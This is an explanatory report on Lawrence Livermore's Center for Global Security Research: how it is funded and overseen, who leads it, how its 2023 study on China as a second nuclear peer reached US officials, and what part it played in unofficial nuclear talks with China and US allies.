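# Livermore's Center for Global Security Research: its government sponsors, dialogue partners and influence on US policy

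## What is CGSR, and who pays for and oversees it?

The Center for Global Security Research (CGSR) is a small policy research group inside Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a US nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California. The laboratory founded it in 1996. Its analysts hold workshops, write papers and talk to officials about how nuclear-armed states might deter, fight or bargain with one another. On its website, CGSR describes itself as a "bridge" between scientists and engineers and the people who make national security policy, and says its work is entirely unclassified and nonpartisan. There is some support for the nonpartisan claim in its choice of non-resident fellows, who in 2024 included Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated an arms treaty with Russia for the Obama administration, and Christopher Ford, who ran nonproliferation policy at the State Department under Donald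 Trump.

CGSR's field uses several specialized terms. Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack by making the likely harm to it too great or its success too doubtful. Extended deterrence is the US promise to deter attacks on its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and assurance means convincing those allies that the US will keep that promise. Strategic stability exists when nuclear powers have little reason to strike first or to race for more weapons.

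Diplomats also sort international talks into tracks. In track 1 talks, officials speak for their governments. Track 1.5 talks include outside experts and officials who attend in a private capacity, while track 2 talks include only outside experts. The distinction matters for CGSR's unofficial talks with China and US allies because nobody in a track 2 meeting can commit a government to anything.

The center divides its work into three categories. Under "listen and learn," it invites outside speakers to Livermore to help people at the laboratory understand what Washington wants and what is changing abroad. Under "support," it provides analysis to help the laboratory's leaders plan and national leaders make and carry out policy. "Intellectual leadership" covers workshops, commissioned research and publications, including the Livermore Papers on Global Security, a monograph series that began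 in 2016. Much of this work serves the laboratory itself, so it would have no visible effect in Washington even if CGSR did it very well.

CGSR's agenda used to be broader. The center's *About CGSR* (2006) described it as an "outreach effort" of the laboratory and listed past topics that ranged from missile proliferation and terrorism to critical infrastructure, globalization and supercomputing. Today CGSR focuses mainly on nuclear matters, with deterrence, assurance and strategic stability as its top priorities, though it still recruits for work on energy and biosecurity.

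### The chain of authority

The Department of Energy owns the site of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and is responsible for US nuclear warheads. It does that job through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the department. NNSA hires a contractor, Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC (LLNS), to run the laboratory, and keeps a field office at Livermore to oversee the contract. The laboratory's annual report for 2025 lists four organizations that manage LLNS: the engineering company Bechtel, the University of California, BWXT Technologies and Amentum.

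Kimberly Budil directs the laboratory under LLNS. The chair of LLNS announced her appointment in January 2021, with the concurrence of the Department of Energy and NNSA, according to UC Davis' *Ph.D. Alumna to Lead Livermore Lab*. Budil also heads the contractor itself, as president of LLNS.

CGSR sits directly under her. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Center for Global Security Research Postdoctoral Researcher* (2025), a job advertisement, lists the organization as the Office of the Director, as do advertisements for CGSR student posts from April 2026. The center is therefore separate from the laboratory's Global Security directorate, a much larger program organization with a similar name. CGSR's resident staff are employees of the contractor, not civil servants, and NNSA has no direct line of command over them.

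CGSR's products are unclassified, but its postdoctoral post requires a Q clearance, the Department of Energy's authorization for access to nuclear weapons secrets. The holder must also produce finished analyses that meet the needs of "other LLNL managers". Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Senior Analyst* (2025), a notice for a more senior post at the center, calls for someone who would also contribute to projects at NNSA and the Department of Energy, and lists experience with classified issues as desirable. CGSR's staff can therefore help with work that outsiders will not see, so the public record probably understates what they do.

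The laboratory is legally a federally funded research and development center. Federal procurement rules use that term for an organization that an agency sponsors, usually for many years, to meet a research need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. The operator gets access to government plans, data and facilities that a normal bidder would not see. In return, it must act in the public interest, avoid conflicts of interest and not use its privileged position to compete with private firms. CGSR therefore works closer to weapons designers and officials than all but a few independent think tanks. It also belongs to an institution that earns most of its money from nuclear weapons. That is a reason to read its papers on the need for such weapons with some care, but it is not evidence that anyone has steered their conclusions.

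Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's publications, including CGSR's, carry a standard disclaimer. The laboratory's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development FY98 Annual Report* is labelled "work sponsored by an agency of the United States Government", with a notice that neither the government nor the University of California, then the contractor, vouches for its accuracy or accepts liability. The usual wording today names LLNS instead of the university and adds that the authors' views are not necessarily those of the government or the contractor. A CGSR paper is therefore not a statement of US policy. The same disclaimer appears on the laboratory's reports about lasers, so it does not show which office paid for a particular study.

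### The money

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory received $3.706 billion in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 through September 2025), according to its *Lab at a Glance* (2025). These figures are for the whole laboratory, not for CGSR. Defense Programs, the part of NNSA responsible for warheads, provided about 64 percent of the money. The Department of Defense, which some recent documents call the Department of War, provided about 10 percent. The 2024 column comes from the previous year's edition of *Lab at a Glance*.

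| Source of the laboratory's funds ($ million) | FY2025 | FY2024 |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA Defense Programs (weapons) | 2,384 | 2,125 |
| Department of Defense | 380 | 333 |
| NNSA nonproliferation and counterterrorism | 267 | 260 |
| Energy Department, applied energy | 223 | 83 |
| Safeguards and security | 175 | 178 |
| Energy Department, Office of Science | 118 | 97 |
| Energy Department, other | 53 | 45 |
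| Other outside sponsors | 51 | 65 |
| Other Energy Department contractors | 38 | 44 |
| Department of Homeland Security | 17 | 17 |
| Construction | not listed | 2 |
| Total | 3,706 | 3,250 |

The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table* (2026), part of its budget request to Congress, lists $2,404.9 million for weapons activities at Livermore for 2025, within one percent of the laboratory's number. The two figures are less comparable than they look, since the department counts site security and cybersecurity as weapons activities, while the laboratory appears to list most of that on a separate line.

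CGSR does not publish its budget or headcount, and the laboratory's funding figures do not list the center separately. The closest available staff count comes from the menu on CGSR's *Thrust Areas* page in April 2024, which listed 18 names under leadership and fellows, three administrators and nine non-resident fellows. Postdocs and student researchers were on separate pages. The whole laboratory had 9,340 employees in October 2025.

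Salaries give a rough idea of what CGSR costs. The senior analyst post of 2025 paid between $168,780 and $214,032 a year. If all 21 leaders, fellows and administrators earned that much, the payroll would be about $3.5 million to $4.5 million, or about a tenth of one percent of the laboratory's funds. This is only a guess, because some fellows may work part-time, administrators presumably earn less, and the figure leaves out benefits, travel, workshops and overhead.

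Neither CGSR nor the laboratory has published how the center's funding reaches it. The money could come from laboratory overhead (a charge on all the laboratory's programs that pays for shared functions), directly from NNSA programs, or from outside sponsors paying for particular projects. The laboratory also has internal funds for its managers to invest. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) describes one that pays for efforts across several directorates, including "sponsor engagement". That fund could in principle cover a policy center.

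CGSR is part of the Office of the Director, so the best guess is that laboratory overhead covers its core costs. Its analysts' work on NNSA and Energy Department projects may also bring in program money. If overhead does cover the core costs, every customer of the laboratory, including the Department of Defense, pays a small share of them without having ordered anything from the center. CGSR would then have more freedom to choose its subjects than a think tank that depends on grants, and the laboratory's $380 million from the Department of Defense would not show how interested the Pentagon is in CGSR.

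### How NNSA grades the contractor

NNSA's main regular means of influencing LLNS is an annual rating that determines how much of its fee LLNS earns. NNSA sets goals and criteria in a performance plan. Its Washington and field offices then collect information on LLNS's performance, including findings from the contractor's own assurance system. After the year ends, NNSA rates LLNS on each goal.

The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) divides a fee of about $51.1 million for fiscal year 2025 among six goals: 40 percent for nuclear weapons work, 15 percent each for leadership and day-to-day operations, and 10 percent each for nuclear security abroad, science and construction. LLNS earned an overall rating of "Excellent" and 91 percent of the fee, or about $46.6 million. Its lowest score was 76 percent, for operations, partly because of unresolved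 security problems.

The evaluation does not mention CGSR, and none of its objectives includes research on deterrence strategy. The closest is support for nonproliferation and arms control, where NNSA credited LLNS with technical work such as analyzing environmental samples for international inspectors. Under nuclear counterterrorism and emergency response, NNSA also praised LLNS experts for helping to change its understanding of risks from AI, but it did not connect this work to CGSR.

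The center's small size does not fully explain its absence from the document, which mentions an iPad system that tracks security officers' fitness and 80 tons of scrap steel sent to Idaho. NNSA probably does not buy CGSR's work as a separate item under the contract. Officials may still read its papers and attend its workshops, but no part of the fee visibly depends on the center, so the document does not show that NNSA values CGSR's advice.

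### The people in charge

Ronald Lehman directed CGSR in the later 2000s. Bruce Goodwin led it for about two years until 2015, while also serving as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's associate director at large for national security policy and research. Brad Roberts took over in late April 2015. He said in the laboratory's *Roberts takes reins of Laboratory think tank* that he took the job to help "rebuild the bridge between the technical and policy worlds" and to start a national discussion of nuclear weapons and deterrence in the 21st century.

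The word "rebuild" is striking because the laboratory had set up CGSR as such a bridge nineteen years earlier. Roberts thought that the national laboratories had become less able since the end of the Cold War to supply technology that served the national interest. He planned to work with the other two weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, on "a coherent technical message to the policy world". He also wanted new research on how a future conflict between nuclear powers might unfold, with equal attention to the adversary's strategy and US strategy.

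Before joining CGSR, Roberts spent 12 years on the research staff of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does studies for the Pentagon. He then moved to the Pentagon, where he was the deputy assistant secretary in charge of policy on nuclear weapons and missile defense from 2009 to 2013. He was policy director of the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Obama administration's statement of what US nuclear weapons are for and what forces the country needs, and of a parallel review of missile defense. He then oversaw how the department carried them out. By his own account, the job also included leading NATO's review of its deterrence posture and creating comparable arrangements for consulting Japan and South Korea. Because he worked on the 2010 review as a government official, it is not an achievement of the center. After leaving government, he spent 15 months at Stanford University, where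 he wrote *The Case for U.S. Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century*.

His deputy, Michael Albertson, also worked in the federal government, for 16 years. The UC Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation's *Mike Albertson* profile lists him in the Pentagon's nuclear and missile defense policy office from 2018 to 2020, where he helped run talks on extended deterrence with NATO and Asian allies. Roberts had worked in the same field under a different administration. John Warden, a senior deterrence analyst at the center, previously handled strategic stability and arms control at the National Security Council. Careers like these help CGSR gain access to officials. They also make its influence harder to isolate, since an official who listens to Roberts may do so as much because he is a former Pentagon policymaker as because he heads a research center.

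The UC Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation's *Public Policy and Nuclear Threats Boot Camp* (2026), the program of a summer course held that July, still lists Roberts as director and Albertson as his deputy. Neither the laboratory nor CGSR appears to have announced a change since then, so Roberts would still be in charge in December 2026, more than eleven years after he started.

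## How does its work on deterrence reach officials, and has policy followed?

CGSR has no formal role in making US nuclear policy. Officials come across its ideas at meetings, in briefings and papers, and through former colleagues who work at the center. On the main question of recent years, how to deter China and Russia at the same time, US policy has moved partway toward what the center's experts recommended. But the military raised the question first, and there is no public evidence that CGSR caused any particular decision.

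### Meetings, briefings and people

The center does much of its work on deterrence in closed workshops, followed by public summaries. In December 2023, for example, people from policy, military and technical jobs met for two days at Livermore to discuss how Russia's and China's competitive strategies had shaped their nuclear forces, and how the United States should compete. *Long-Term Competition and Nuclear Deterrence* (Péczeli, Buchanan and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the discussion.

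The center's annual conference, Strategic Weapons in the 21st Century, brings in a wider group. Livermore and Los Alamos jointly sponsored the 19th conference, held on May 8, 2025, less than four months into Donald Trump's second term. Hoell, Wesson and colleagues report in *Continuity and Change in U.S. Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* that it drew people from the weapons laboratories, the federal government, the military, think tanks, universities and allied countries. Some of the discussion concerned decisions the administration had yet to make. Experts warned that a full Nuclear Posture Review (NPR) could waste precious time, and one panelist suggested a "mini-NPR" to give the weapons complex early direction. An official could take such an idea back to the office, but outsiders could not trace it because the conference's rules forbid attributing remarks to anyone.

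Study groups are easier to trace because their members put their names to a report. CGSR has used them since its early years. In the late 1990s, it and the National Defense University, a Pentagon school, convened experts on US nuclear policy for the next century. The Naval Submarine League, an association for the submarine community, presented the experts' analysis to its readers.

Among CGSR's customers, US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which operates US nuclear forces, has the best-documented link to the center, but the public record of it consists mainly of one request and one talk. Roberts told The Washington Times (2023) that CGSR produced its report on China that year because Admiral Charles Richard, then STRATCOM's commander, had asked for it. STRATCOM does not appear to have confirmed this publicly. On June 21, 2023, Roberts presented the report to Strategic Multilayer Assessment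 (SMA), a Pentagon program that brings outside research to military commands. NSI, a research company that supports the program, summarized the talk in *China's Emergence as a Second Nuclear Peer* (2023), which places it in a series on deterrence. Another NSI listing calls the series the "SMA STRATCOM Speaker Series", so the command's staff were presumably the main audience, though neither listing gives attendance.

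There is less public evidence that the center's work reaches NNSA. Its job notices mention projects for the agency, but no dated briefing is public. The closest evidence is the center's *From Stewardship to Transformation* (2025), a paper that Roberts edited on how the United States should respond to eroding deterrence. Its authors include Kimberly Budil, the laboratory's director, and an official who had left the Pentagon's Joint Staff that June. Budil already deals with NNSA as head of its contractor, so she has little need of a CGSR paper to make her views known there.

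The 2023 China report reached Representative Doug Lamborn, the Republican who then chaired the House subcommittee on strategic forces. He told The Washington Times that its "stark findings" should be a call to action. Press accounts of the report do not mention testimony to Congress by anyone who wrote it.

People also carry ideas between the center and the government. Roberts and his deputy, Michael Albertson, had both worked on nuclear policy at the Pentagon before they joined the center. Elbridge Colby probably made the most important move in the other direction. A member of the 2023 study group, he became under secretary of defense for policy, the Pentagon's top policy job, in April 2025. But Colby was a guest of the center rather than an employee, and he had written about China and nuclear strategy for years, so CGSR can't take much credit for his views.

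CGSR also teaches people who may become officials. It runs the Public Policy and Nuclear Threats boot camp with the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation. This summer course is for graduate students and people early in their careers. Some of them will presumably go on to work in government, but the course might take a decade or more to affect policy, and its effect would be very hard to separate from that of everything else participants learned.

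### The 2023 report on China

In March 2023, CGSR published *China's Emergence as a Second Nuclear Peer*, a 71-page report on how US nuclear strategy should change now that China was on course to join Russia as a nuclear power of roughly the same rank as the United States. Roberts chaired the group of 18. Its members included Albertson and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Should Consider Expanding Nuclear Arsenal to Cope with China and Russia* (2023), Colby; General Robert Kehler, a former commander of STRATCOM; and Robert Soofer, a Pentagon official in Trump's first term.

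The military argument depends on US strategy, which calls for the ability to strike an enemy's nuclear forces, partly to limit the damage they could do in a war. China was building three large fields of missile silos, and the group expected it to have 390 long-range missiles in silos by 2036. Targeting these silos without neglecting Russia's forces would require the United States to have more warheads ready for use. The group judged existing US forces "only marginally sufficient" even for the needs of 2023.

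According to *LLNL Center for Global Security Research's Study Calls for Changes* (Edwards, 2023), the report made about 60 recommendations; NSI's figure of more than 100 also includes findings. The group wanted the US to urgently review its nuclear policy, keep the triad of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers that carries its strategic weapons, and plan early for using the new B-21 bomber in nuclear missions.

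Another recommendation was to demonstrate "uploading", putting stored warheads back on missiles and bombers that can hold more than they carry, which is much faster than building new weapons. At the time, New START, a treaty with Russia, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Roberts described uploading as the answer to China's new silos. For the longer term, when the size of China's force is uncertain, he put more emphasis on new weapons for regional wars, including SLCM-N, a submarine-launched nuclear cruise missile. The group also suggested making some land-based missiles movable by road, so that an enemy could not easily destroy them all.

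In his June briefing, Roberts argued for relying on diplomacy as well as weapons, by building better relations with future leaders in Moscow and Beijing in the hope that they would be more willing to negotiate limits.

Lynn Rusten, who had worked on arms control in the Obama White House, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a US buildup would defeat its own purpose, because Russia would match it and China would react to it, so the United States would never equal the two combined. She wanted to keep mutual limits with Russia and press China to talk. Much of this disagreement depends on whether the United States must be able to target both countries' nuclear forces at once. If a secure ability to retaliate is enough, China's silos create little need for more US warheads. But if the United States must also be able to target those silos, Rusten's approach would leave it short of warheads, and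 the shortage would grow as China built more silos.

### What happened afterward

Congress had already set up the Strategic Posture Commission, a bipartisan group of 12, to review the same problem, and the commission issued its report in October 2023. In 2024, President Biden approved new guidance for planning the use of nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon sent Congress an unclassified account of it that November. The table compares some of the study group's main ideas with what came next.

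| Study group, March 2023 | Commission, October 2023 | US policy since |
|---|---|---|
| Review nuclear strategy urgently | Change strategy to deter Russia and China together | 2024 guidance requires plans to deter Russia, China and North Korea simultaneously |
| Keep the triad | Keep it and finish replacing its weapons | Unchanged; already policy in 2023 |
| Demonstrate uploading | Prepare to upload some or all reserve warheads | New START's cap expired in February 2026 |
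| Plan early for the B-21 | Buy more B-21s than planned | The bomber program, older than both reports, continues |
| Explore road-mobile missiles | Study whether they are feasible | The Air Force was still planning on silos in 2025 |
| Consider SLCM-N | Field more nuclear options for regional wars | Congress ordered the missile in December 2023; it may not arrive until the mid-2030s |

Some of these matches are very weak evidence of influence. Every recent administration has kept the triad, and Republicans in Congress were already pushing for SLCM-N when the study group endorsed it. Road-mobile missiles are a better test, because few people in Washington were proposing them. But that idea dates from the Cold War, and the commission could easily have found it elsewhere.

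The commission met from July 2022 to August 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commission on the U.S. Strategic Posture*. CGSR's report appeared about eight months into that period, leaving the commission five months to use it. None of the five study group members named above sat on the commission. Rose Gottemoeller did, and CGSR listed her as a non-resident fellow in April 2024. That is a personal link, but the listing dates from after the commission had finished, and a fellowship doesn't show that she brought the study group's recommendations to the commission.

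Better evidence would be a commissioner's account of changing position because of the report, or a citation of it in support of a particular recommendation, but neither is publicly known. In the clearest citation, CGSR's *From Stewardship to Transformation* credits the commission with capturing "the essence of the problem". According to the summary of the May 2025 conference, the commission also played a "pivotal role" in shaping US nuclear policy, and Congress wrote its recommendations into defense authorization acts. The summary does not credit CGSR's own study with any of this influence.

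The matches are also less surprising because a small number of specialists were writing for several projects at once and reading the same Pentagon estimates of China's arsenal. *Project Atom 2023* (Williams, Hartigan and colleagues, 2023), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, addressed the same two-peer problem. Its contributors included Soofer from CGSR's group and two members of the commission, Franklin Miller and Leonor Tomero. These specialists could have reached similar conclusions without CGSR.

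STRATCOM had raised the problem even earlier. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that Richard told the Senate in 2021 that the country faced two nuclear-capable "strategic peer adversaries at the same time", for the first time in its history. If Roberts is right about the request, Richard then asked CGSR to work out a response. He had handed over command by the time the report came out. The center turned a concern the military already had into detailed, unclassified proposals that members of Congress could discuss in public. This useful work may have helped the proposals along, but that is different from changing the government's mind.

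Only timing connects the study group to the 2024 guidance. The unclassified account said that the United States might need to adapt the size or makeup of its forces. This is close to the group's view, but the account did not order an increase. The full guidance is classified, so it could draw more directly on CGSR's work without outsiders knowing.

The strongest evidence against influence comes from the center's own workshop on December 9 and 10, 2025, where participants compared the forces and prospects of the United States, Russia and China. Arroyo, Buchanan and colleagues report in *The Dynamic Tripolar Strategic Balance* that there had been "no adaptation to the U.S. strategic military posture" in response to Russia's new weapons or China's buildup. Participants blamed a lack of political will rather than technical limits. The study group had called for urgency nearly three years earlier,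 and Colby had been in office for eight months.

Experts who want a larger effort have a reason to describe the current one as feeble, so their verdict should be discounted somewhat. It also concerns forces rather than plans. The 2024 guidance and the order to build SLCM-N were real changes, but neither had put a new weapon into service. The workshop was still discussing the group's most immediate proposal, putting more warheads on existing missiles, as an option.

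New START's expiry in February 2026 removed the legal obstacle to uploading but did not commit the United States to it. The following month, the Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) still urged the government to make basic choices about nuclear policy. In late 2026, US policy still centers on the program the study group started from, which is to keep the triad and replace its aging missiles, submarines and bombers.

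NNSA has credited Livermore with helping on the Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. CGSR's analysts may have contributed, but the credit is not evidence that they did, because it went to the laboratory as a whole. Such a review also needs technical answers from weapons designers, for example on whether an existing warhead can do a new job and how long the change would take, and Livermore employs thousands of people who could supply them.

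### A weapons laboratory's interest

Livermore would gain from some of the policies its center discusses. SLCM-N is the clearest example, because the laboratory is designing the missile's warhead. The Biden administration did not want the missile when the study group urged the government to consider it. At the May 2025 conference, speakers called it a critical capability and worried that it would arrive too late. According to Hoell and colleagues, the discussion also produced a proposal that the administration direct the national laboratories, two of which were sponsoring the event, to look for alternatives that could be ready sooner. The conference summary also calls for sustained spending on weapons science and praises results from the National Ignition Facility, Livermore's giant laser.

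This can matter even if everyone acted in good faith. People who spend their careers at a weapons laboratory probably tend to find weapons useful, and a center can shape a discussion through its choice of speakers without dictating the conclusions. Critics have made this kind of argument about the wider nuclear establishment. Mello (2023), writing for the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization in New Mexico, attacked the Strategic Posture Commission's report as a gift to contractors in *Posturing ourselves to death so contractors can thrive*. Rusten did criticize CGSR's study, but for its policy rather than its authors' interests. No prominent critic appears to have accused CGSR by name of a conflict of interest.

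In the center's defense, it publishes its arguments, so opponents can check and answer them. Its reports carry the laboratory's usual disclaimer about the authors' views. The summaries also record disagreement. In December 2025, participants split over whether the United States could still expect to win a war against its nuclear-armed rivals, and some questioned whether improving its ability to destroy enemy nuclear forces was the right priority. Not every conclusion favors more work for the laboratory. According to the May 2025 summary, there is no current technological need to resume nuclear testing.

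These are good reasons not to dismiss the work as lobbying. The disclaimer is the weakest of them, because stating whose views a paper expresses does not remove an interest in its conclusions. Anonymity also limits what outsiders can check. For example, a reader of the May 2025 summary cannot tell whether the person who wanted the laboratories to find a faster alternative to SLCM-N works for one of them.

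## What part does CGSR play in unofficial talks with China and US allies?

CGSR has played a small part in unofficial nuclear talks with China. Other organizations ran the main series, which the Pentagon funded from 2004 to 2019. Brad Roberts attended most of the meetings, many of them before he came to Livermore. In 2020, after the funding had stopped, CGSR organized a two-day review of what the talks had achieved. Its best-documented work with US allies is a number of workshops with foreign guests.

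### The talks in Beijing and Hawaii

American researchers proposed a regular dialogue with China. In 2002 Bates Gill, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, held an informal roundtable in Beijing on nuclear issues, and he and other participants then pressed Washington for regular talks. Donald Rumsfeld, George W. Bush's secretary of defense, wanted the US and Chinese militaries to "demystify" themselves to each other, and the two governments had almost no official talks on nuclear weapons. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), a Pentagon agency that counters threats from weapons of mass destruction, agreed to fund the US side.

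According to *Taking Stock* (Roberts 2020), the report on CGSR's review, experts met 22 times, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. DTRA spent about $5 million in all, or roughly $227,000 a meeting. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll 2020) also mentions a March 2017 session in Washington, which seems to fall outside that count.

Gill's think tank ran the first meetings. Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, then had the main role for many years, and the Naval Postgraduate School convened the meetings in Hawaii. The main Chinese organizer was the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, which has ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

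CGSR was not a convener. Roberts was briefly a co-organizer, most likely while he worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which DTRA also used as a convener. Nine of the 11 Beijing meetings took place before he took over CGSR in April 2015.

These were track 1.5 talks, so officials and serving officers attended in a private capacity. The first Beijing meeting had 29 participants, and later ones had more than 80. The Chinese side came to include diplomats, weapons scientists and officers of the Second Artillery (now called the Rocket Force), which operates China's nuclear missiles. Its officers sat in the back row at first and later presented papers. The Americans included officials from the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, as well as retired commanders of STRATCOM. According to Santoro and Gromoll, the organizers consulted US officials on the message before each meeting and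 briefed them afterward. The talks could therefore inform the US government directly, without going through CGSR.

The two sides spent four or five years agreeing on what basic terms meant. "Deterrence", for example, suggested blackmail to the Chinese. Their most persistent question was whether the United States accepted mutual vulnerability, meaning that each country could still do terrible damage to the other after being struck first. American delegates replied that this was an "objective fact", but that no president could say so to Congress or to allies such as Japan. The Chinese also objected to US missile defenses, arms sales to Taiwan and plans for fast non-nuclear missiles that could hit China's nuclear forces.

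The Americans wanted to know how large China's arsenal would become and why China would not join official talks. They also doubted that China, if it were losing a war, would keep its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. In 2008 they learned that China's leaders had reviewed this promise and kept it. They also heard that the leaders had decided to improve the quality of their forces rather than greatly increase their numbers, because a large increase would not fit China's "peaceful rise".

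Artificial intelligence came up, but probably not in much depth. Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general, lists it among the technologies the two sides discussed. Li Bin, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, recalls that new technologies other than missile defense got little or no attention. These accounts, both from Roberts's report, could both be true if AI was on the agenda but never got a serious session of its own.

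### Why the money stopped

The United States had always meant the series to lead to official talks. By 2013 the Obama administration had waited two years for China to answer an invitation. Chinese participants began to argue that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones worked so well, and US officials warned that they might stop supporting the series.

In 2018 the Chinese side postponed that year's Beijing meeting, citing new US sanctions on a PLA department and its head. No Rocket Force officers came to the last Hawaii meeting, in 2019. DTRA decided that year to end its support, gave the Chinese until March 2020 to reschedule the Beijing meeting, and formally ended the series when they did not. Roberts adds that the meetings were producing fewer new insights, that US officials felt they had to carry out their threat, and that DTRA wanted the money for talks among allies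 and partners.

Chinese participants put more of the blame on the Trump administration's combative approach. US visas had become harder to get, and Yao reports that officials at American airports harassed several of her colleagues. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies. Ending the series was a reasonable way to apply pressure if the main problem was Beijing's refusal of official talks. If it was the general collapse in relations, the decision removed one of the few remaining contacts and gained nothing.

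### The 2020 review

CGSR proposed the review and organized it with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, a think tank with ties to China's foreign ministry. They held it online on September 21 and 22, 2020, with 12 experts from each country. Four of the Americans were from Pacific Forum and only one, Roberts, was from CGSR, though four of his colleagues observed. Two of the Chinese experts worked at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The review was a true dialogue because it had a Chinese partner and a delegation from each side, but it was held only once.

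Unofficial contact with Chinese experts is sensitive for a weapons laboratory. US and Chinese nuclear laboratories ran technical exchanges in the 1990s, but these ended in 1998 amid accusations in Congress that China had stolen US secrets. Chinese experts in the Beijing and Hawaii talks still cited the episode as a reason to be wary of working-level cooperation.

Four participants wrote papers for the review, and their overall judgments differ less than their complaints.

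| Author | What the talks achieved | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yao Yunzhu, retired PLA major general | Some consensus, trust and better advice to both governments | Relations fell apart after Trump took office in 2017 |
| Li Bin, Tsinghua University | Mutual understanding and some agreement among experts | New technologies got too little attention |
| Lewis Dunn, former US ambassador | Trust and insight into Chinese thinking | Little follow-up, and too little effect on worsening relations |
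| Brad Roberts, CGSR | More than he had expected | No official talks, and no change in US policy |

Yao and Roberts disagree most clearly about mutual vulnerability. Yao lists as a point of consensus that both countries must accept some degree of it, while Roberts writes that the United States never answered China's question about this. Yao is probably describing the delegates' views and Roberts the US government's position, which illustrates the limits of track 1.5 talks. American delegates could concede the point in private for years without any change in what Washington said.

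Dunn is the most critical of the four. He complains that the meetings kept returning to the same grievances and that good ideas were not followed up. For instance, experts from each country gave briefings on how US missile defenses affected China's deterrent, but nobody turned them into a joint study. Chinese participants had lower expectations and argued at the review that unofficial talks could be useful without leading to official ones.

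None of the four names a US or Chinese policy that changed because of the talks. Roberts says the talks "informed" US policy, partly by testing ideas on the Chinese, but gives no example. He also writes that US policy "has not been adaptive to insights gained in these meetings."

On missile defense, for example, US officials kept assuring China that their defenses were too limited to stop a large attack. Chinese experts explained that China planned to absorb a first strike and retaliate with its few surviving missiles, which even a limited defense might stop. The Americans in the talks understood the argument, but Washington did not change its assurances to address it.

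Li comes closest to naming a result, crediting talks among officials and experts with helping to prepare the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. But he means such talks in general, and the test ban came eight years before the Beijing series began. Experts also had limited influence in China. They apparently agreed that Beijing should accept the US invitation to official talks, but the Communist Party's leaders rejected their advice.

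Some of what the Americans learned also went out of date. Chinese participants had said that Beijing would not seek parity with the United States and preferred improving its weapons to building many more. *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach 2026) estimates that China now has about 600 warheads and may have 1,000 by 2030. That is a large increase, though still far fewer than the United States has. Roberts was already asking in 2020 whether China had changed course. He presumably drew on what he had heard in Beijing and Hawaii when he chaired CGSR's 2023 study group on China.

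Everyone who has assessed the series in detail took part in it, and participants tend to think their own meetings worthwhile. Santoro was a co-organizer, and DTRA funded his review with Gromoll, which still found only "mixed success". Two years later, Santoro wrote in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (2022) that questions about the talks' real impact were "unanswered and most certainly unanswerable." That seems too pessimistic, since government records could show whether officials used what they heard, though nobody has published such records.

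### Meetings with allies

CGSR's workshops differ from the Beijing series. The center chooses the questions, invites individuals rather than national delegations, and needs no partner organization abroad. It held its third annual workshop on extended deterrence on February 26 and 27, 2019. *"Compete, Deter, and Win" in a Trans-Regional Perspective* (Durkalec, Gasser and colleagues, 2019) reports that 10 of the 65 participants came from allied countries in Europe and 12 from allies in the Asia-Pacific region. The remaining two-thirds or so were presumably American.

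The workshop took its title from the Pentagon's 2018 defense strategy, which called on the United States to "compete, deter, and win". Participants thought that allied experts understood well how Russia, China and North Korea hoped to win a regional war, but that neither the allies nor the Americans had a well-developed idea of how their own side could win. Some allies were uncomfortable with the word "victory", and NATO's discussions tended to stop at the first day of a war. Participants also reported that allies still worried about the US commitment to defend them.

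NATO consults as a group, while Asian allies mostly deal with Washington one at a time, so a meeting that brings them together can be useful. But according to Durkalec and colleagues, lessons from one region had limited use in the other because the alliances, geography and adversaries' methods differed. US officials can learn what worries allied experts at a workshop like this, though it can't reassure an allied government as a formal promise can.

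Apart from any talks, the center also publishes work on alliances. Its *Aligning Arms Control with the New Security Environment* (2024), for example, includes a chapter on the future of arms control at NATO.

CGSR has an indirect link to a long-running track 1.5 forum that includes China, Japan, North Korea, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), the center's partner in its summer course, runs the forum. IGCC's *Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue* lists 37 sessions since 1993 and names the Energy Department's nonproliferation bureau as an early funder. Albertson, Roberts's deputy, sits on IGCC's steering committee, according to IGCC, but that does not show that he takes part in the forum or that CGSR helps run it.

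### Who talks to China now

Albertson also works on a project that the Geneva Graduate Institute runs with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on what nuclear forces the United States might need over the next two decades and what kinds of arms control might go with them. *U.S. Future Options for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control* (Ibrahim, Long and Ford, 2026) lists him among eight contributors, seven of them from US institutions. IGCC and two foundations helped pay for a pilot workshop in November 2025, and the Sandia weapons laboratory is cooperating on the next phase. Although its host is Swiss, the project is mainly a debate among Americans rather than a channel to China or allied governments.

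CGSR still studies diplomacy with China. In May, it compiled a reading list on arms control with Russia and China, apparently for a workshop on three-way nuclear diplomacy (Center for Global Security Research, 2026). But other organizations run the best-known unofficial talks.

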